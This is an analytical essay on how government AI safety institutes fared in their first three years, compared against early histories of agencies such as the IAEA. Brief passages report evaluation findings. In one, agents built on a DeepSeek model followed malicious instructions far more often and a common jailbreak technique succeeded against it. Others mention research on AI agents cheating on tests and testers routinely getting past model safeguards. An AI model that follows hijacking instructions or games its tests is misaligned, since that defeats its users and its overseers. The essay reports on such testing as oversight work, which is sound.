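# Early histories of technical agencies as base rates for judging AI safety institutes

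## What does it mean to judge a young agency by a base rate?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and five other jurisdictions had followed by the time the think tank IAPS published *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*. Their main work is safety evaluation, in which staff give a model a range of tasks to learn, for example, whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also do research, help write standards and work with one another. The British, American and Japanese institutes have no regulatory powers. Several of these bodies have since changed their names, but the older term is still used for the group.

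The American institute had a bad third year. It took a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). When the Associated Press published *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that autumn, the center still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. How much this should lower an outsider's estimate of the center's chances of doing useful work in ten or fifteen years depends on how agencies with similar beginnings turned out.

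Four older examples offer some evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in 1975, licenses and inspects civilian reactors. The United States has had a federal aviation safety regulator since 1926, and the current one is the Federal Aviation Administration. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies set up in 1988, assesses published climate research for governments.

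### The inside view and the outside view

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, called the reference class. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a 1993 paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo, builds on this idea by contrasting two ways of forecasting. A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the details of the case, such as the plan, the people and the foreseeable obstacles, while one who takes the outside view starts from how the other cases in the reference class fared.

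Kahneman's own example comes from the 1970s, when he assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, to recall other teams at the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years, as Kahneman recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'*. Fox added that this team was a little below average. The outside view therefore gave the team a somewhat less than 60% chance of finishing, and almost no chance of finishing in the time its members had estimated. Fox had also given an optimistic estimate, although he already knew how the other teams had fared.

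The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of that forecast a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the method. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class gives a roughly correct first estimate, which the details of the case can then raise or lower.

*Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth* (Theising, Wied and Ziggel, 2021) summarises a procedure that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 for deciding how far to adjust an estimate. The forecaster finds the spread of outcomes in the class, makes an inside estimate, judges how well such estimates have tracked results, and then moves the estimate toward the class average accordingly. Suppose the textbook team's inside estimate was two years and the average for teams that finished was eight and a half. If the correlation between such estimates and actual results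 were 0.3 (an invented figure), the team's forecast should have been 0.3 of the way from the average to the inside estimate, or about six and a half years.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the same reasoning is easiest to follow by counting. Imagine 100 agencies, of which 60 do their job well at the age of fifteen and 40 do not. Suppose that half of the good ones and three quarters of the bad ones had a chaotic third year. Then 30 good and 30 bad agencies had the chaos, so an agency that had it has a 50% chance of turning out well, ten points below the base rate. Now suppose instead that half of each group had a chaotic third year. That makes 30 good agencies and 20 bad ones, so the chance is 60%, the same as the base rate. Early trouble should lower the estimate only to the extent that it is more common among agencies that go on to fail, however alarming it looked at the time.

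### Which agencies belong in the class?

Choosing the 100 agencies is harder than doing the arithmetic, because a large class includes cases that have little in common with the one being judged, while a class of close matches may be too small to support a conclusion. Theising and colleagues could at least test their choices, because they had records of 21,808 American firms. They tried grouping the firms by several traits and found past operating margins especially useful for forecasting sales.

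A base rate for safety agencies has to come from a small number of cases. If each agency had a 70% chance of lasting, all four agencies in a sample would last about 24% of the time. If the chance were 95%, all four would last about 81% of the time. A perfect record from four cases therefore fits either rate reasonably well. Those four may also have come to mind because they lasted, which would make their record weaker evidence.

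The choice of reference class can settle the answer before any evidence comes in. CAISSI is a safety body for a hazardous technology, like the NRC, but it has no power to regulate and deals in technical findings, which makes it closer to the IPCC. It is also a small unit inside a government department. An agency's legal basis (a treaty, a statute, a resolution or an executive decision) may matter more than its subject, since an executive decision is the easiest of these to reverse. An optimist and a pessimist can each find a class that suits them, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls "reference class tennis". *Outside View*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of two people who compare the invention of the internet with different things, one with the invention of agriculture and the other with television, and neither can persuade the other. Yudkowsky also objects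 that the experiments supporting the outside view used new cases that closely resembled the old ones.

In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman offered a partial remedy, which is to use several classes and compare them. He thought Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford scholar of large projects, would advise this. If the classes agree, the forecast is probably about right; if they disagree, it needs more thought. People can still dispute which class to use, but each side has to show the other classes as well as its own.

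The outside view still has two limits. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects* (2013) acknowledges that suitable precedents are harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) defends the method for most projects but acknowledges that, because it relies on precedent, it can miss unprecedented extreme outcomes. Both limits apply when someone uses a base rate from nuclear power and aviation for AI.

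### What counts as trouble, and what counts as success?

"Early turbulence" means leadership loss, reorganisation, renaming, budget shock or public crisis in an agency's first fifteen years. CAISSI meets several of these criteria. Its budget is small, but the available evidence does not show a budget shock. The Associated Press put it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

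A mandate shift is a change in what an agency is charged with doing, not in its name or parent department. A government can remove the word "safety" from an agency's name without ending its safety work. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* still described CAISSI as a unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities and helps test them before deployment. Legislators sometimes do the reverse, removing half of an agency's duties while keeping its name.

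An agency's effectiveness needs three separate measures. The first is whether it survives. The second is whether it competently does the inspections, tests or assessments it exists to do. The third is its effect on the outcome it exists to change, such as the number of accidents.

Agencies survive without functioning well, or function well without improving outcomes, more often than one might expect. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, a body of the country's senior military officers, have lasted since the 1940s. Yet *Flawed by Design*, Zegart's study of how American national security agencies came about, finds that the Joint Chiefs performed poorly for nearly forty years because of how their founders designed them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside and publishes the results, but if Americans drove many more miles next year, road deaths could rise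 even if the agency ran every test well. On a smaller scale, Kahneman's team finished its textbook, but by then the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used it.

Outcome is the hardest of the three to judge, because it requires guessing what would have happened without the agency. Survival is the easiest, which makes it tempting to use in place of the other two.

### The year-three test

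The institutes are about three years old, so the fair comparison is with other agencies at three. To apply the year-three test, an observer takes an agency's state three years after its founding, writes down the forecast a sensible person would have made from it, and then checks whether the forecast held. Kahneman asked Fox much the same question about other teams at the same stage. The forecast has to leave out everything that came later, because anyone who knows that an agency ended up strong will find early signs of strength.

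Three years is a short record for judging an agency. Some studies of new firms, discussed in *"The liability of newness" revisited* (Yang and Aldrich, 2017), found that firms rarely fail in their first months, while they live off their initial resources, and become more likely to fail as those run out. Theorists called this a "liability of adolescence". A new agency may be protected in a similar way by founding money and a friendly minister, so a third year without trouble could mean only that this protection hasn't run out.

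The window is fifteen years because an agency will usually outlast its founders and the government that created it in that time, and will probably meet at least one serious test. But an agency that closes in its fifth year has only five years in which to lose directors or suffer scandals, while one that lasts has all fifteen. A simple count of troubles would therefore make turbulence look like a sign of long life. Comparing agencies at the same age avoids this.

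Survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from cases that lasted, is a more serious problem. In the example of the 100 imaginary agencies, someone who studies only the 60 good ones learns that half of them had a chaotic third year and concludes that chaos is harmless. But half of the good agencies were chaotic both in the version where chaos was a ten-point disadvantage and in the version where it made no difference. The two versions differed only in the failures, which this person never looked at.

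Real data sets have the same gap. Theising and colleagues report survivorship rates of 89.61% over three years in their company records and 48.20% over ten, so a ten-year growth rate from those records leaves out more than half of the cases. Yang and Aldrich found that earlier researchers had mostly sampled from registers of established firms, which left out ventures that collapsed before they could register. Using a survey that had screened 31,845 Americans to find people just beginning to start a business, they found a much higher risk of early failure than previous research had.

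The IAEA, the NRC and the IPCC come to mind easily because they still exist. The base rate of survival drawn from them alone would be 100%, so the reference class also has to include technical bodies that governments abolished.

### Does early trouble last, or does it build agencies?

There are two rival expectations about what early trouble does to an organisation. One is that it leaves a lasting mark. The usual starting point is the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's 1965 essay *Social Structure and Organizations*, which made two arguments that people often confuse. The first is that new organisations are fragile, because strangers have to learn to work together and find resources quickly. Stinchcombe called this the "liability of newness". The second is that organisations keep the form that their founding period gave them. His example, which *Social structure and the founding of organizations*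 (2010) reprints, is urban construction, with its specialised crafts, subcontractors and craft unions. That arrangement took shape in European cities before the industrial revolution and has persisted partly because it suits building work and partly through tradition and vested interest. Later scholars called the effect imprinting, and The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management's *Imprinting* reports considerable historical evidence that organisations founded in the same period and region resemble one another more than chance would explain.

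Stinchcombe, however, was writing about conditions at the founding, and a director who resigns in the third year does so later. His argument applies to the resignation only if it is a symptom of a founding condition, such as the job having little authority or the agency having no strong patron. That is plausible, but it needs evidence in each case.

Zegart's account is more relevant to public agencies. Rival departments and the armed services had interests to protect when Congress and President Truman created the postwar security bodies. The Navy's opposition crippled the Joint Chiefs from the outset, and the Central Intelligence Agency began without the legal authority it needed. Such flaws lasted where nobody powerful had both the wish and the means to fix them. But *Flawed by Design* shows that the National Security Council overcame its early handicaps because several presidents used loopholes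 in the founding law to remake its staff.

The rival expectation is that an agency acquires its powers through early trouble. Founders often settle for a weak agency because opponents would block a stronger one. A focusing event, which is an accident or scandal that makes legislators or member states change an agency, then makes opposition politically risky. The agency may now get money and authority that it could not get at its founding. Some people have a milder version of this hope for CAISSI. The Associated Press reports that they expect closer ties with the White House to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding, while critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings.

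Yang and Aldrich's results give this side some indirect support. Only a few founding conditions lowered a venture's risk of failure. Founders' later work in raising further resources, settling into routines and winning outside recognition mattered far more, even after controlling for financial performance. But founders may work hardest on ventures that already look promising, and a business owner can seek new investors, which the head of a government unit usually can't do.

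The two expectations lead to different predictions. If flaws from the founding persist, the weaknesses visible at year three should still be there at year fifteen, whatever crises came in between. If crises strengthen agencies, agencies should have gained their new powers in the years just after a crisis, and those with few early crises should have gained fewer powers.

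## What happened to the AI safety institutes in their first three years?

The executive branch created the US AI Safety Institute, and there is still no law establishing it. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. A month later the Commerce Department set up the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that does measurement research and helps industry write technical standards. The institute's early tasks were to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and run a consortium of outside organisations, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

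The institute also planned to fund outside research, which quickly worried some members of Congress. In December 2023, six members of the House science committee wrote to NIST's director that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and asked how NIST would award the grants. Focus Technica's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* lists Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, among the six. He later sponsored a bill to make the institute permanent.

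Under Biden, the leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the US institute and to follow the administration's testing guidelines, according to the Associated Press.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, in his first week back in office, and the institute's first director left soon afterwards. The institute stayed open. Congress had never authorised it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out, so the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could change it as he chose. In June 2025 he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new list of duties.

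### From Safety Institute to CAISI

Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists the institute's new duties, most of which have some counterpart in its earlier work.

| Area of work | AI Safety Institute | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
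| Testing models | Assessed AI risks in general, with developers' voluntary cooperation | Tests for "demonstrable" risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements |
| Standards | Worked on benchmarks and standards for transparency, robustness and reliability | Writes security guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards |
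| Other agencies | Set up a taskforce on national-security testing | Coordinates testing with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Foreign AI systems | Not a main task | Checks rival countries' systems for backdoors and covert influence, and tracks how widely people use them |
| International competition | Not a main task | Compares American systems with those of rivals |
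| Foreign regulation | Not a main task | Opposes "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign rules for American technology |

The center kept most of its predecessor's functions. Obernolte said in January 2026 that the two versions had "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. But the range of risks narrowed, and the last three rows of the table are largely new.

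Those additions gave the center a mild form of dual mandate, a duty to both promote an industry or technology and police its safety. It is mild because CAISI cannot police anyone, but the people who test American models for dangers now also have to help American technology win abroad. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) gave the center five focus areas. Three were the spread of AI through the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad and competition with China. The other two were the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries.

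The center's best-known publication shows how the two duties can mix. In 2025 its staff compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. They also tested how easily an attacker could hijack AI agents, models that carry out tasks for a user. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on the leading American models. When the testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, that DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

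Those results are useful for anyone choosing a model, but in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick presented them as proof that "American AI dominates". Some of the benchmarks were also private, so outsiders could not check all of the work.

By March 2026 the center had agreements with three leading AI developers. These gave it access to models before and after release, and waived the usual terms of service so that its staff could try to break the safeguards. It had also published research on how AI agents cheat on tests, released draft guidelines for automated evaluations and received about 400 responses to a public request for advice on agent security. That is a fair amount of work for a small unit, and it came after a new president took office, the center lost its first director and "safety" was dropped from its name.

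### Two directors and a halt to publication

The center's worst trouble came in April 2026, when the administration picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director and dropped him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had properly started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, while Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still onboarding. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. If they were right, his removal is strong evidence that the director was vulnerable to political disputes but weak evidence about how well the center was working.

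His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. When the Commerce Department introduced Fall in April as the center's next director, it did not say the appointment was temporary. After he resigned three months later, a Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that it had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had only recently joined NIST, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still empty in November.

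Between those two departures, the White House took more control of testing. In May, its officials told the center to take down an announcement of agreements with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In early June, Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order put national-security agencies in charge of a classified test of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside can catch a mistake.

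About a week after the order, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. The original account is a Wall Street Journal story, which Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Its unnamed sources said that the center was still testing models internally, but that the halt had put the center's future in doubt. Some officials also thought that the order had given work CAISI was already doing to a new group.

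On that account, the halt was supposed to last only while officials put the order into effect. The White House had finished its testing framework by early August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but kept it confidential, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish results. Members of Congress began asking that month why the center had stopped publishing its reports, and three months later it still hadn't resumed. The work of putting the order into effect is therefore no longer a good explanation for the halt, although officials may consider that work unfinished.

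Some joint work did reach the public. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the center under a February 2025 agreement. It has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. But Scale published these results itself, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes, so DualChem is not evidence that the government had lifted the halt on its own assessments.

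Good testing had not given the center much influence either. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The center appears to have tested the technology days beforehand, and Fall reportedly received a briefing. But presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision, and the test results seem to have counted for little.

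### Does moving closer to the White House help or hurt?

In October the center became CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" replacing "AI" in its name. Shortly before that, Trump had signed an order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The new name fits that order and doesn't seem to have come with a new list of duties.

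A change in who supervises the staff may matter more. On 12 October, CNA carried a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier, so the shift may have begun around the time Burns lost the job. By November, two former officials were describing a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, saying the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. All of these accounts come from unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

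Critics see a loss of independence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, objects that the administration is turning model safety into a national-security matter, decided in secret and at the president's discretion. He expects risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights to get less attention as a result. The halt to publication supports his worry about secrecy, and it happened while the AI center was still formally under the Commerce Department.

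The case for the move is that the center was already being ignored. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce and wanted the center's leaders closer to the people making decisions on AI. This explanation is plausible after the Anthropic episode, when the center had test results but little influence. The move could also bring the center more money. Kratsios told Congress in July that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

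Both sides could be right, since an agency can gain influence inside government while losing the freedom to tell the public what it finds. So far the loss is easier to document than the gain, because the reports have stopped and the new money has not arrived.

### Ten million dollars and an unfinished bill

The center's annual budget stayed at $10 million from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026, while the number of powerful models and its own duties both grew. A loan from a federal technology fund brought the amount it could spend in 2026 to about $15 million. The center also has to hire people who could earn far more at the companies whose models they test.

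On 25 June 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, which would put the center into law. It would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Transformer's sources gave a different reason, that House rules capped the bill at $20 million.

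The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would keep the center inside NIST and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council. The commerce secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts at higher pay than normal civil-service rules allow.

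The bill would leave the center's main weaknesses in place. Testing would still depend on voluntary agreements, and the director would have no power to regulate. No government in the United States could regulate companies using the information they hand over. The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to. An earlier draft, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), required the director to publish standards and guidelines, but the committee's version dropped that requirement.

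If this bill had been law in 2026, it would not have barred the dismissal of a director after four days. It would have let the director decide whether to publish, which might have made the June instruction more awkward, but a director whom the administration can replace will probably follow its wishes. The law's main benefit would be to make it harder for a president or commerce secretary to close the center outright. That protection would end after five years, when the whole section expires. If Congress passed the bill at the end of 2026, the center would need a new law when it was eight years old.

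Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December, but the Senate would also have to approve them.

### The British institute

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up earlier in 2023. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can reshape it about as easily as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reshaped the American one.

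Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech in Munich in February 2025, four months before the United States renamed its own institute. The government gave the British institute a new team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, including its use to make images of child sexual abuse. It also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Yet in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change".

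These statements aren't fully consistent, but the change was small. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle described staff who were already focusing on weapons, cyberattacks and the possibility that AI could undermine human control, and not on bias or free speech. Loss of human control is a safety question by any ordinary definition, and it stayed in the remit even though "safety" had been dropped from the name.

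The British institute has much more money than its American counterpart. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, according to Associated Press figures. Transformer estimates British funding at almost six times the American figure, but it counts the American loan, so the two estimates nearly agree. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

In December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. Its staff had needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, but several hours for a later generation, about 40 times as long. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. The share of apprentice-level cyber tasks that models could complete had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation &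 Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

Developers have used the British institute's findings too. In their safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic both listed several weaknesses that the institute had found and none from CAISI, the American center. The comparison is rough because companies choose what to include and CAISI may report problems privately. Still, it is some of the best public evidence of how the two bodies performed in their third year.

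The institute's leadership has also changed. A former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ became interim director in September 2025. Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026, and two months later he shared the title with Nate Burnikell. But the institute kept publishing, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister on AI.

### What happens when a developer says no

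The British institute has no power to make a company hand over a model. This became a practical problem on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee chair that nobody outside the United States had received access.

The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release in the same week, as the government pointed out in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Cairncross's office had reportedly asked both companies to keep these models from the British until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended this as the normal policy for new American models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic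 could withhold new AI models*.

The White House reversed course after Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, lobbied for access. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported the reversal on 12 October, 17 days after ITPro had reported the request and nearly six weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1. The disruption itself probably lasted longer than the 17 days between the two news stories.

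The episode was short, but it exposed a weakness that more funding can't fix. The leading developers are mostly American, and the British institute can test their models early only if the companies agree and Washington does not object. A capable staff helps because it gives developers a reason to want the tests, but it did not prevent the interruption, which a minister had to lobby to end.

Meanwhile, the institute's standing at home was rising. At the end of November, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned the prime minister about the growing use of AI to build more advanced AI. They thought that, on the current course, capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, but called this view "highly uncertain". They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough for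 much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

Burnham took the warning to a committee of MPs and asked the institute to publish the letter. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also gave it the job of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered its expertise to other countries. A research body with no formal powers can hope for little more influence than having the head of government repeat its findings in public. It is unclear whether that influence will last beyond this prime minister.

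### The other institutes

Japan and Singapore set up institutes in 2024, Japan through its Information-technology Promotion Agency and Singapore through an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Canada and South Korea followed that November. All four had "safety" in their original names, and they joined Britain, the United States and others in an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco that month. The network later dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the members' shared technical work more closely and is easier for a government that dislikes the word "safety" to accept.

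### New names and new functions

The institutes' name changes are a poor guide to what they were doing. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, it added work on crime and ruled out a focus on bias and free speech, but testing for the most serious risks continued. Lutnick changed the American center's mandate when it was renamed in June 2025, adding competition with China and opposition to foreign regulation to its duties. The change to CAISSI in October 2026 seems to have affected only the name.

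In June 2026 the American center, CAISI, kept its name and went on testing models but stopped telling outsiders what it had found. This was the biggest change in what it could do for the public, because companies choosing a model and legislators deciding whether to regulate one could no longer use its assessments. It was not strictly a mandate shift, since publication was a way of doing the job and nobody formally took the job away. The June executive order went further by giving the National Security Agency the decision on which models need special handling, a role for which CAISI would have been an obvious candidate.

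Counting name changes in a comparison with older agencies would therefore exaggerate the British institute's troubles and miss some of the American institute's. It would be better to track each body's duties, access to models and freedom to publish during its early years.

### The two institutes at three

Both institutes reached the age of three in November 2026, with few formal powers between them and very different prospects.

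| | United States: CAISSI | United Kingdom: AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | No permanent director; NIST's director is acting head; some officials reportedly answer to the White House | Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell |
| Money | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Roughly $80 million a year, judging by the American budget |
| Legal basis | Executive decision; a bill has passed a House committee | Unit of a government department, with no statute of its own |
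| Mandate | Tests for national-security risks, supports standards and promotes American AI | Studies serious risks from AI, including crime and loss of human control |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary, and open to interruption by Washington |
| Output | Internal testing continues; public model assessments stopped in June 2026 | Publishes research and advises the prime minister |

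The two institutes differ least in their legal basis. Neither has a statute, so either government could close its institute without asking the legislature. A weak legal basis cannot explain on its own why the American center had such a bad third year while the British institute gained influence. They differed much more in money and political support. The British institute had a larger staff, a minister who fought for its access and a prime minister who wanted its advice. The American center had admirers in Congress and in the AI companies, but the officials with power over it in 2026 wanted its work kept inside the government.

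## How did the IAEA go from a weak start to running nuclear inspections?

The IAEA began with a much firmer legal basis than either AI institute has. Its statute is a treaty that 81 countries approved unanimously in October 1956 and that took effect in 1957. Even so, in its first four years the agency did very little of the work its founders had planned, and its members fought over almost everything, including who should run it.

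### The bargain of 1957

The idea for the IAEA came from "Atoms for Peace", a speech President Eisenhower gave to the United Nations in December 1953. Countries with nuclear technology would help others use it for electricity, medicine and research. In return, the recipients would let inspectors check that they weren't using it to make weapons. Inspections were necessary because much of the equipment can serve both purposes. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further for a bomb, and a reactor that runs on uranium produces plutonium, which a country can extract and use in a weapon.

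The American motives were mixed. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay on the agency as a precedent for regulating AI, Elisabeth Röhrlich argues that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks and to turn public attention away from nuclear weapons. She adds that countries eventually adopted the inspection rules they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

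The IAEA had a dual mandate from the beginning. It would also take in nuclear fuel from countries that had it and supply it to those that didn't.

### How an inspection works

*Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* (Brown, 2012) defines safeguards as the measures the agency uses to verify that a country can account for its nuclear material and isn't misusing its civil nuclear plants to pursue weapons. Under the kind of agreement most countries now have, the government first gives the agency a declaration that lists all its nuclear material and describes the design of each plant that handles it.

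Each plant then records how much nuclear material comes in, goes out and remains, and the government sends regular reports to the agency in Vienna. Inspectors visit to check those reports against the plant's records, and the records against the material. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and take small samples for a laboratory to analyse. They also put seals on containers and cameras in storage areas so they can tell at the next visit whether anyone has opened or moved anything.

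The central sum is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships out 450. It should have 250 kilograms left. If inspectors find 246, 4 kilograms are unaccounted for. Someone may have taken them, or the instruments may be slightly off. An error of 1% on the 500 kilograms received would explain the gap. But 4 kilograms is half of the 8 that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a first bomb. At a large plant, ordinary measurement error can be as big as the theft inspectors are looking for, so they also rely on seals and cameras.

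The accounts can reveal that material has gone missing from the government's list. They can't reveal material that the government never put on it.

### A fuel bank with no fuel

None of this routine existed in 1957. The fullest account of the early years is David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). Fischer helped negotiate the statute and then worked for the agency until 1981, and the agency published his book. He had little reason to exaggerate its early failures, so his account of them is fairly strong evidence, though he may be generous to his colleagues. Röhrlich's later book, *Inspectors for Peace*, is independent and draws on newly opened archives, according to the Wilson Center's page on it.

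The first part of the IAEA's plan to fail was a fuel bank. Under the statute, members would tell the agency how much nuclear material they could spare and deliver it on request. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, and promised to match what others offered before July 1960. The Soviet Union offered up to 50 kilograms and Britain 20. Almost none of it reached Vienna. The agency never needed storage or guards for the fuel, and it never drew up the scale of charges the statute required.

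The IAEA started weakly partly because demand for its services was low. Nuclear power spread more slowly than governments had expected, and a country that wanted a reactor could deal directly with the supplier more quickly and at no extra cost. The United States, the agency's chief patron, also preferred to deal directly. Bilateral agreements let Washington choose its partners under congressional oversight, whereas the agency would have had to serve any member, whatever its politics or alliances. American officials could also point out that the agency had no effective inspection system, but the agency had little chance to build one while its most important supplier was making separate arrangements.

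In 1958 the United States agreed to accept inspections by Euratom, a nuclear community that six western European countries had just formed, in place of the IAEA's. Fischer considers this the agency's most serious setback. It shut the agency out of the region where, apart from the United States, nuclear power seemed most likely to flourish.

### A divided board

The first director general, Sterling Cole, had chaired the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Soviet Union objected to having an American in the post, while western Europeans resented his high salary, his expensive projects and his ignorance of nuclear science. But Cole was willing to oppose Washington. He criticised the American bilateral deals and unsuccessfully fought the Euratom decision.

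The Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, supervised him closely and required a written report every two months, though there was little to report. The board met 84 times between October 1957 and June 1958 and 72 times in the following year. It spent 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first staff for the safeguards division, which the full membership had already approved. A dispute over whether to give official standing to a left-wing federation of scientists lasted nearly two years and ended when the board tacitly stopped granting it to anyone.

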